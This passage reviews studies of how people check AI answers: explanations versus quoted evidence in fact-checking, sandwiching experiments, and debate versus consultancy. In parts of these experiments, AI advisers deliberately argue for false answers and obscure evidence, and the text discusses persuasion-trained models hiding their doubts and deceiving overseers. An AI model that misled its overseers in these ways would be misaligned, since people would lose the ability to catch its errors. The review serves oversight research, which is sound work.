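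*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The path works like a certificate in complexity theory, so finding that it crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

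In their contrasting example, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive. The AI highlights the words that influenced it most, which praise the special effects. The review does contain this praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover this, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the original task.

On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found it by luck. It matters more whether the person knows enough to use the explanation. Anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall, but to check a diagnosis against a prostate scan, a person has to know where the prostate is and what a dark patch might mean.

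If people could verify perfectly, even an inaccurate AI would be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, working with an AI that gets only 10% right but whose answers are easy to verify. The person accepts the correct 10% and classifies the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This calculation uses the formula for questions with many options, with *a* and *r* set to 1 and *g* set to the person's unaided accuracy.

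To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves after the results were published. Many of the 24 also involved predictions that people could not verify from any explanation, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. A better test would keep the task the same and change only what people see.

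### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues ran such a test on 280 sentences written by Google's Gemini, all of which their AI fact-checker had judged with 62% confidence or less. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly, so someone who always accepted its verdict would also score 60.5%. Ten groups of laypeople, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences, and everyone could search the web.

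One group had no help from the AI. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus the quotations the AI picked as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning (with the evidence behind it), its verdicts and its confidence. The tenth saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

| What the group saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
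|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two groups) | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | worse |
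| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group with no help, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the split by whether the AI was right.)

The verdicts could raise or lower accuracy considerably. People who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they fell from 61.5% to about 45%, judging by their overall score. Quoted evidence helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and it was the only display that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. People who saw the quotes did better than both the AI and the group with no help, as Fok and Weld would expect.

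"When the AI was wrong" refers to the AI's verdict, which the evidence group never saw. An AI can pick out useful quotations and then misread them, so a person who sees only the quotations may reach the right verdict even when the AI did not. The quotations came from the search results, which helped little on their own. Perhaps the AI's selection helped, although the difference between the evidence group and the group given search results was not significant.

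The harm done by verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The gain from evidence had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine displays with no help. If none of them had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a *p*-value this low by chance about 19% of the time. When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy, people scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without, but the difference was not significant. The harm from showing verdicts with evidence and reasoning had a *p*-value below 0.001, and it was just as clear among people who could earn the bonus.

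### Faster judgements and missed errors

People often use AI explanations to save time. In two experiments that measured the time saved, people who read explanations were the fastest but caught the fewest errors.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 laypeople check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. Everyone saw the AI's answer along with either the whole article, the three passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant, or an explanation written by a language model.

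| Support | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates and the fact that 30% of the answers were wrong. All three groups scored above the 70% they would have got by accepting every answer, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people given explanations missed about 59% of the errors, compared with 19% for people given passages.

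Which support is best depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of its answers had been right, people with explanations would have scored 92%, compared with 89% for people with the whole article and 84% for people with passages. If half had been right, people with explanations would have scored 69%, and both other groups 82%. These estimates assume that the rates in the last two columns stay the same, but in practice they would probably change too.

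The explanations made this an unusually hard test. The researchers asked one model for plausible wrong answers and then asked for a justification of every answer, right or wrong, although the model sometimes objected to a wrong one. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so it was reasonable for them to accept its judgement. People might catch more errors with explanations from an AI that had been asked to find them.

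For short answers, such as the location of a study, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were more accurate than people given explanations. They also did somewhat better than people given passages, though not significantly, perhaps because three passages can leave out something that a summary should include.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar trade-off with GPT-3.5, a much older model. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge 20 claims each, half of which were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool whoever checked them.

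| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | not given |

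The two approximate figures come from weighting the split by GPT-3.5's accuracy, which was 78%. No group did better than that, so each group would have scored at least as well on average by copying GPT-3.5's verdict. This includes the people who had the passages, even though the passages contained all the necessary evidence for about four claims in five.

GPT-3.5 was also less accurate without the passages, judging 59.5% of the claims correctly, almost the same share as people who saw only the claim. The passages raised its accuracy by 18.5 points and people's by 14. Much of the value of its explanations therefore seems to have come from the passages, which GPT-3.5 turned into text that people could read in less than half the time.

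Some people did see through wrong explanations. When Si and colleagues read their reasons, the most common, in 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then named a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A layperson who has only the explanation can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true, so they have little reason to reject a wrong explanation that is consistent.

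Explanations do not always save time. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people shown any of the AI's displays took longer than people given no AI help, and those shown only search results took the longest. The group without AI help could already search the web, so the others may have had more to read.

### Evidence alongside an explanation

The results so far suggest that adding evidence to an explanation only partly solves the problem, even though it gives people a way to verify the answer. In Si and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both passages and an explanation scored 43%, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. The experiment had too few people to be sure of either difference. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment, where the people who did worst on the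 AI's errors saw the quotations along with its reasoning and verdicts.

So Fok and Weld's condition may be necessary but not sufficient. Evidence lets people verify an answer, but they have less reason to do so when they are also given a verdict.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 laypeople eight claims each, with an AI's verdict, its confidence and two documents that people could open with one click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

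| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

People used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to this. The explanations did lead people to open fewer documents, though people went back to the documents when an explanation seemed weak. Several people said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation.

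The design probably made it easier to resist a wrong verdict, because the alternative to accepting it was to "do more research", which people could choose without working out whether the claim was true. In the other experiments, people who doubted the AI had to commit to a different verdict. Someone who chose more research may have caught an error or may just have been cautious, since people also turned down 27% of the right verdicts.

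The convenience of the documents may also have mattered. About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, where a language model listed its sources as links, people clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time, though the links were still associated with less over-reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar finding that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones.

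Most people never open the sources, so it is hard to see how the sources could help them verify an answer. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the sources' good reputation. Relying on reputation helps when an AI lists good sources only for good answers, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that attaches a respectable link to a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names for this reason, and people then looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. Evidence, like an explanation, can persuade people by how it looks.

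### Changing the form of the reasoning

Another approach is to supply reasoning without endorsing a verdict. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, people who saw both scored 56%, up from 35% with the ordinary explanation alone. Where it was right, they scored 73%, down from 87%, and their overall accuracy fell.

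One claim, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time with 2,326 wins, shows why. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, and the explanation against said he ranked fifth. The second was right, but neither gave readers a way to check. In about 42% of their comments, people said they based their decision on the strength of the two arguments. Presenting both sides removes the recommendation without adding anything people can verify, which may also be why the opposing outputs in the experiment by Jain and colleagues made so little difference.

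People's preferences are a poor guide to which form is best. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) presented a model's reasoning in several formats, with errors inserted into some of it. People preferred the more structured formats but were better at finding the errors in a plain chain of thought, where the model writes out its steps one after another.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that improving a justification on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because rewording an explanation gives the reader nothing new to check it against. But in the Lojban and law experiment, AI-written research questions pointed people towards outside information and accuracy did not improve.

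### Candidate answers to hard questions

Almost none of the statements in these fact-checking experiments required specialist knowledge. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, included questions that do, from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed laypeople its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Other laypeople answered the same questions without these suggestions, so the experiment compares answering with something close to checking. The comparison is imperfect because people without the suggestions could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

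Across 122 questions, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. When the model's own answer was right, their accuracy rose 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

These totals include logic puzzles and transcripts in which people had to spot a deceptive AI. Four of the question sets test knowledge, factual search or reading:

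| Questions | Number | Without suggestions | With suggestions | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 36.1% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 0% |
| FACTS Search (facts to find on the web) | 20 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 16 | 35.4% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| All four | 59 | 28.2% | 38.4% | 33.9% |

Each question had three answers from different people, so the rows for expert-level questions rest on few questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the number of right answers rose from one to four out of 33. On GPQA, it rose from 13 (36.1%) to 16 out of 36. The right answer to every GPQA question was the first option. Xu and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed the results much, but anyone who tended to pick the first option when unsure would have got an inflated score. The 36.1% is therefore not comparable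 with the 34% that GPQA's original non-experts scored.

Half of the extra right answers were to QuALITY questions. For these, readers have the text and can use a suggested answer to decide what to look for in it. In a slightly larger set that included 30 QuALITY questions, Xu and colleagues found that the suggestions changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on ten of those 30 and from right to wrong on one.

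On FACTS Search, by contrast, the suggestions hurt more often than they helped. They corrected the majority on one of the 30 questions and misled it on eight, each of which came with two wrong suggestions. People could have verified these answers too, by searching, but the amount of work may explain the difference. Many of the questions require several searches, each building on the last, such as finding the year a politician was born and then who won an election that year. Xu and colleagues conclude that suggestions help when they make verifying easier, and that people use them as a shortcut on tedious questions. Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, in which an explanation helps by reducing the effort required. These results suggest that verification has to be easy enough that people will do it, so it isn't enough to test whether it is possible.

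Xu and colleagues describe their overall result as over-reliance, although people's average accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong. The FACTS Search questions are better evidence of over-reliance, as is what people did when the model's own answer was wrong. They adopted a suggestion in 61% of those cases and were then right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right 29% of the time.

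The gain also shrinks when several people's answers are combined. The majority answer was correct on 35.6% of the 59 questions without suggestions and 39.0% with them, a gain of three points instead of ten. On FACTS Search, the majority's accuracy fell from 45% to 30%, even though the average person's rose. A majority vote removes mistakes that people make separately, but people who see the same two suggestions may make the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove. FACTS Search had only 20 questions, so the drop could also be chance.

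### People who have had practice

The value of each part also depends on the checker's skill. Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, many of whom had by then done more fact-checking. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Practice improved their accuracy about as much as the quoted evidence had improved the earlier group's.

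Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these people. The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so as people got better at judging for themselves, following it could lower their accuracy more.

A bonus for accuracy did not have the same effect as practice, and it did not stop verdicts from misleading people. People could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, those who had no help did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but not significantly better overall.

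For most sentences, the AI was confident and usually right, so people had little to add. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and a majority vote of people for the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, this method scored 89.3% with people who had no help, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It scored 91.3% with people who were shown quoted evidence, but many of them had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the two-point difference. When both groups had practice, the scores were 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

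## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts judging a stronger model's answers

In most of the experiments described so far, laypeople could look things up. In a sandwiching experiment they usually can't, because the experiment simulates a future in which people have to supervise an AI system that knows more than any expert, and looking things up won't help. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. The name refers to choosing a model whose ability lies between those of two groups of people.

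### The roles in a sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain the roles with one of Cotra's examples, getting medical advice from the language model GPT-3:

- The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated research and amateur advice, so its answers are unreliable.
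- The non-experts, who have no medical training, try to get good advice out of it. They can question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't ask a clinician or read the medical literature.
- The experts, who are clinicians, stay out of the experiment until the end, when they score the result.

If the advice is poor, the researchers change the technique and start again. They want a technique that non-experts can use successfully at the first attempt, because experts will not be able to mark the answers of a system that outperforms all of them.

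### A chat assistant as the stronger model

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version of sandwiching with a now-outdated Anthropic chat assistant. Participants could talk to the assistant but not train it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. Participants did not start with an answer to judge but could ask the assistant for one at any point, so the task mixed answering with checking.

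The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but people had only five minutes. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without the assistant or web search.

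| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant did with the best prompting, and 18 to 28 points higher than people alone. People with AI outscored the AI alone in few of the experiments in earlier sections.

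The sample was very small, though, and the table leaves out one person from each group of five. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, so they were not the non-experts the design requires. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Leaving them out also makes it harder to see cases where the assistant did not help.

People were also overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible but false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check. They concluded that talking to a model in this way is not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

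### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants credited their success partly to careful questioning, such as asking about each option separately and resetting the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that longer questioning was associated with lower accuracy on MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

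Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for some of the gain: people answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. Neither takes more than one message. The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if questioning the assistant helped.

A rough calculation shows that the explanation is at least sufficient. Suppose people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and copy a model with accuracy *m* on the others. Their accuracy is then

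*k* + (1 − *k*)·*m*

If people guess when they don't know, a score of 57.2% on four-option questions means they know 43% of the answers. If they copied the assistant on the rest, they would score 76% with its direct answers, or 80% with the answers it gave under the best prompting. They actually scored 75%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72% to 77%, and the actual score was 77%. People could therefore have achieved both results without catching any of the assistant's mistakes by questioning it.

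The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the ones they don't. If so, people add *k*(1 − *m*) to the model's score, where *k* is the share of questions they know and *m* is the model's accuracy. With *k* at 43%, they add 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time, four points when it is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point when it is right 99% of the time.

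In practice, the gain probably shrinks faster, because an improving model is likely to learn common knowledge first. Once it can correctly answer every question its supervisor can, all its remaining mistakes are on questions the supervisor can't answer. The supervisor then adds nothing by this method, even if the model is still wrong a quarter of the time.

On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy, so people may have used the assistant differently there. According to their notes, several asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, or picked an unusual term out of its reply, and then searched the story for it. They had five minutes, which was enough time to check a passage but not to read the whole story.

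### Questioning a model on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then tested questioning a model on subjects that laypeople would know little about. In this experiment, which came before their trial with a search engine, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They first gave their own answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 using tips drawn from the earlier participants' notes, and answered again. They could not use the web and spent about seven minutes on each question.

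Each person got four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People knew that the model was usually but not always right.

Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Talking to it raised their accuracy to 71% (95% interval 68% to 74%), significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

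Participants used some judgment in deciding whether to accept the model's answers. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Of the 192 participants, 72 (37.5%) correctly answered the one question the model got wrong. The overall score implies that participants answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, so they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

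Even the 37.5% overstates how well people could detect errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had changed its answer and argued for the right option, so people only had to believe it. In another 12, people had, for example, chosen an option by mistake or learned nothing useful. The other 40 people, 21% of the 192, worked out the answer by questioning the model, usually by getting it to contradict itself.

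This method relies on the model contradicting itself, which better models may not do. Non-experts would find no contradiction in the answers of a model that holds a consistent but mistaken view, or of one that deceives competently.

The researchers also offered a bonus to anyone whose way of questioning, when imitated by another copy of the model, would raise the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, but one person came close, raising accuracy from 75% to 84.9% with unusually long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think the length mainly gave the model more room to reason and reconsider, so the improvement may have had little to do with the person's judgement.

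Before questioning the model, half the people also read two arguments it had written, one for each option. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. On the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

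The arguments seem to have worked by making people more cautious. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Because the model was usually right, their final probabilities were less accurate than those of people who had questioned the model without first reading the two arguments. But Recchia and colleagues found no drop in the number of right answers on questions the model had got right. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations for both sides did cause such a drop. This may be because the people questioning GPT-3.5 could follow up on the arguments, while Si's participants could only read them.

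### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Experimenters can also create a gap in expertise by limiting reading time. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a short story is an expert on it compared with someone who has 90 seconds. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes a series of experiments at New York University planned around this idea. The experiments used QuALITY questions, which people answer with about 90% accuracy when they have no time limit.

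In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read stories and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was a short paragraph with up to three quotations. Then 194 people chose between the two answers and could look at the story for 90 seconds. At different times, they had the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and both arguments.

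Participants did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. Adding the arguments had no clear effect. In a later survey, people who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

One explanation was that the writers had worked separately, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, picked the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. The judges could also decline to answer.

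Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after the counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% when they had only the story and quotations. The difference was not significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to decline to answer when unsure.

Beth Barnes, who had worked on OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, commented on Bowman's post that she had also tried debates about a short story and did not expect them to work reliably. People often can't say why they think a text implies something, because their impression comes from its style and word choice, which leaves an honest debater with nothing to show the judge. Paul Christiano, however, strongly suspected that debates with more rounds could settle these questions, and thought a failure would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning.

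Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran such debates. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The two debaters had read the story, but the judge couldn't see it. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so debaters could choose misleading ones but couldn't invent any. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a small part of their score for each extra round.

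The researchers compared this with consultancy. They gave the single adviser twice the space and, in half the sessions, assigned them the wrong answer.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

When people did the arguing, debates led to more accurate judgements than consultancies and were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two when GPT-4 did the arguing. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving people as a consultant, or at exposing deception as a debater.

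The judges' mistakes are consistent with debate pulling further ahead of consultancy as AI systems improve. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better.

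Khan and colleagues (2024) tested part of this prediction with language models of different strengths on the same kind of story question. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed with stronger advisers more often, and so became less accurate in consultancy. Debate gave better results than consultancy in this study too, whether the judges were humans or weaker models.

The two studies compared debate with different alternatives, so together they don't show that Christiano was right and that debate only needed more rounds. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with reading the quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy and had no group that saw only quotations. Their judges began with almost no idea of the answer, so 84% is a large improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. But we don't know how much of that improvement came from the arguments and how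 much from a few well-chosen lines of the story.

### Two kinds of consultancy

Most advisers also don't have to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this arrangement as a worst case for training AI systems on human ratings. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, such training could reward a system for sounding right. Having advisers sometimes argue for answers they know to be false shows how much harm that could do.

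In open consultancy, an adviser who gives a wrong answer usually believes it and so has no reason to hide the evidence against it. The adviser may also be right much more than half the time.

This changes which adviser looks best. Here are two invented advisers, one more persuasive than the other:

| Adviser | Right answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy if half the answers are wrong | Judge's accuracy if 5% are wrong |
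|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less persuasive | 80% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| More persuasive | 95% | 60% | 68% | 92% |

The more persuasive adviser lowers the judge's accuracy in the first test and raises it in the second. The judge does better in the second test mainly by deferring more, and is worse at catching errors. A debate format with 84% accuracy would beat both advisers when half the answers are wrong, but would lose to the more persuasive one when only 5% are.

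Assigning the answers tests how well a method protects people from a capable adviser who is trying to mislead them. Open consultancy tests whether the method is better than asking a good model and believing most of what it writes. A method could pass the first test and still make people less accurate in ordinary use.

Open consultancy has proved hard to improve on. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which weak language models judged stronger ones. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy, though it helped when the stronger model was wrong. Reading both arguments had a similar effect on the people who questioned GPT-3.5. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with open consultancy from a modern leading model.

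Even open consultancy may be too easy a comparison if the adviser has had no training in persuasion. In the original definition, which Recchia and colleagues trace to Roger (2024), the adviser picks its own side but is rewarded during training for convincing the judge. An adviser trained this way might learn to hide its doubts, which could make its mistakes as hard for the judge to spot as deliberate lies.

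### Debates about science and technology

The story experiments gave debaters an artificial advantage by letting them read something the judge hadn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) relied on a real difference in knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, before laypeople who were not allowed to consult outside sources.

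In one example, people had to choose between two accounts of American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true account was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when they proved unworkable. People picked an account, read three rounds of debate between two copies of the model, and picked again. In consultancy, people could question a single copy, which argued for the false account half the time.

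| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.)

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but consultancy did not. Average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than after debate (from 58% to 68%).

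Debate's advantage is less secure than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group began below chance, so its score would probably have risen a little even if people had changed their answers at random. This can't account for the whole rise, because 19 of the 23 people who changed their answers moved towards the truth, and random changes would have moved only 13 or 14.

The final scores are also less impressive than the changes. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, and the nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be chance. Most of the improvement came from people who began with a mistaken belief about the whole topic, such as believing that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false account after reading the case against it.

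Combining judgements helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several of their debate experiments, grouped them in threes and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In one of those experiments, the judges also discussed the debate for a few minutes, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63% before the discussion to 62% after it.

The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA, and no specialists in those fields checked them. They also chose plausible false accounts, so the scores don't show how often people would be misled about science in general. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges reached 70.1% after debate, which again gave better results than consultancy. People knew more about these subjects to begin with and, according to Carro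 and colleagues, gained less from the debates.

### Checking without a search engine

Without a search engine, almost everything a judge learns comes from the system they are judging. They can compare its answer with what they already know, but this helps less as models learn more. They can look for contradictions, and about a fifth of the people who questioned GPT-3.5 found some, but this doesn't work if the model's answers are consistent. A second debater can point out errors, but the judge then has to decide which debater to believe.

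The debate about supersonic flight shows how hard that decision can be. One copy of Claude wrote that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that supersonic passenger travel had never worked and that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. Both sounded confident, and a reader who has never heard of Concorde couldn't tell which was right without a search, though searching for "Concorde" would take only seconds.

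Quotations can partly substitute for a search. In the debates by Michael and colleagues, judges knew that the highlighted lines appeared in the story, so a debater who denied what a passage said would be caught as soon as the opponent quoted it. Those judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 57.6% in the debates about science, where judges had no such guarantee. The people and questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but Parrish and colleagues also found that quotations helped when arguments did not. Jain and colleagues got a similar result when they gave fact-checkers quotations from the web.

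These experiments probably understate how well people can check answers to everyday questions, since most people have a search engine. They are more relevant to questions that no existing web page can settle, such as whether a new proof is sound or whether an AI system is hiding its intentions. But on those questions, a judge may also lack trustworthy quotations.

The ban on searching also affects the comparison with answering unaided. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people gained 18 to 28 points by using the assistant instead of answering from memory or after a hurried look at a story. They might have gained as much from a search engine. The ten people who searched for answers to law, surgery and Lojban questions without AI averaged 73%, slightly more than the 71% for people who questioned GPT-3.5 on similar subjects without search. However, the searchers had about 20 minutes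 per question instead of seven, and none of the sandwiching and debate experiments randomly assigned a group to use a search engine without a model.

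## How seeing an answer first changes the judgement

People who read a supplied answer before making up their minds usually end up closer to it than people who see it later or not at all. This is a mistake only if they give the answer more weight than it deserves, and someone who can't judge a question alone often has good reason to rely on it heavily. Anchoring, confirmation bias, automation bias and reasonable deference are easy to confuse because each can lead a person to accept the same wrong answer.

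### Four ways to accept a wrong answer

Take the contract question about the boat again. The AI answers that there is no contract, because letters of this kind take effect when posted. Suppose the checker knows that the AI is right about 75% of such questions. Before any checking, the odds that the answer is right are 3 to 1. Each new piece of evidence should multiply those odds by

(chance of finding it if the answer is right) ÷ (chance of finding it if the answer is wrong)

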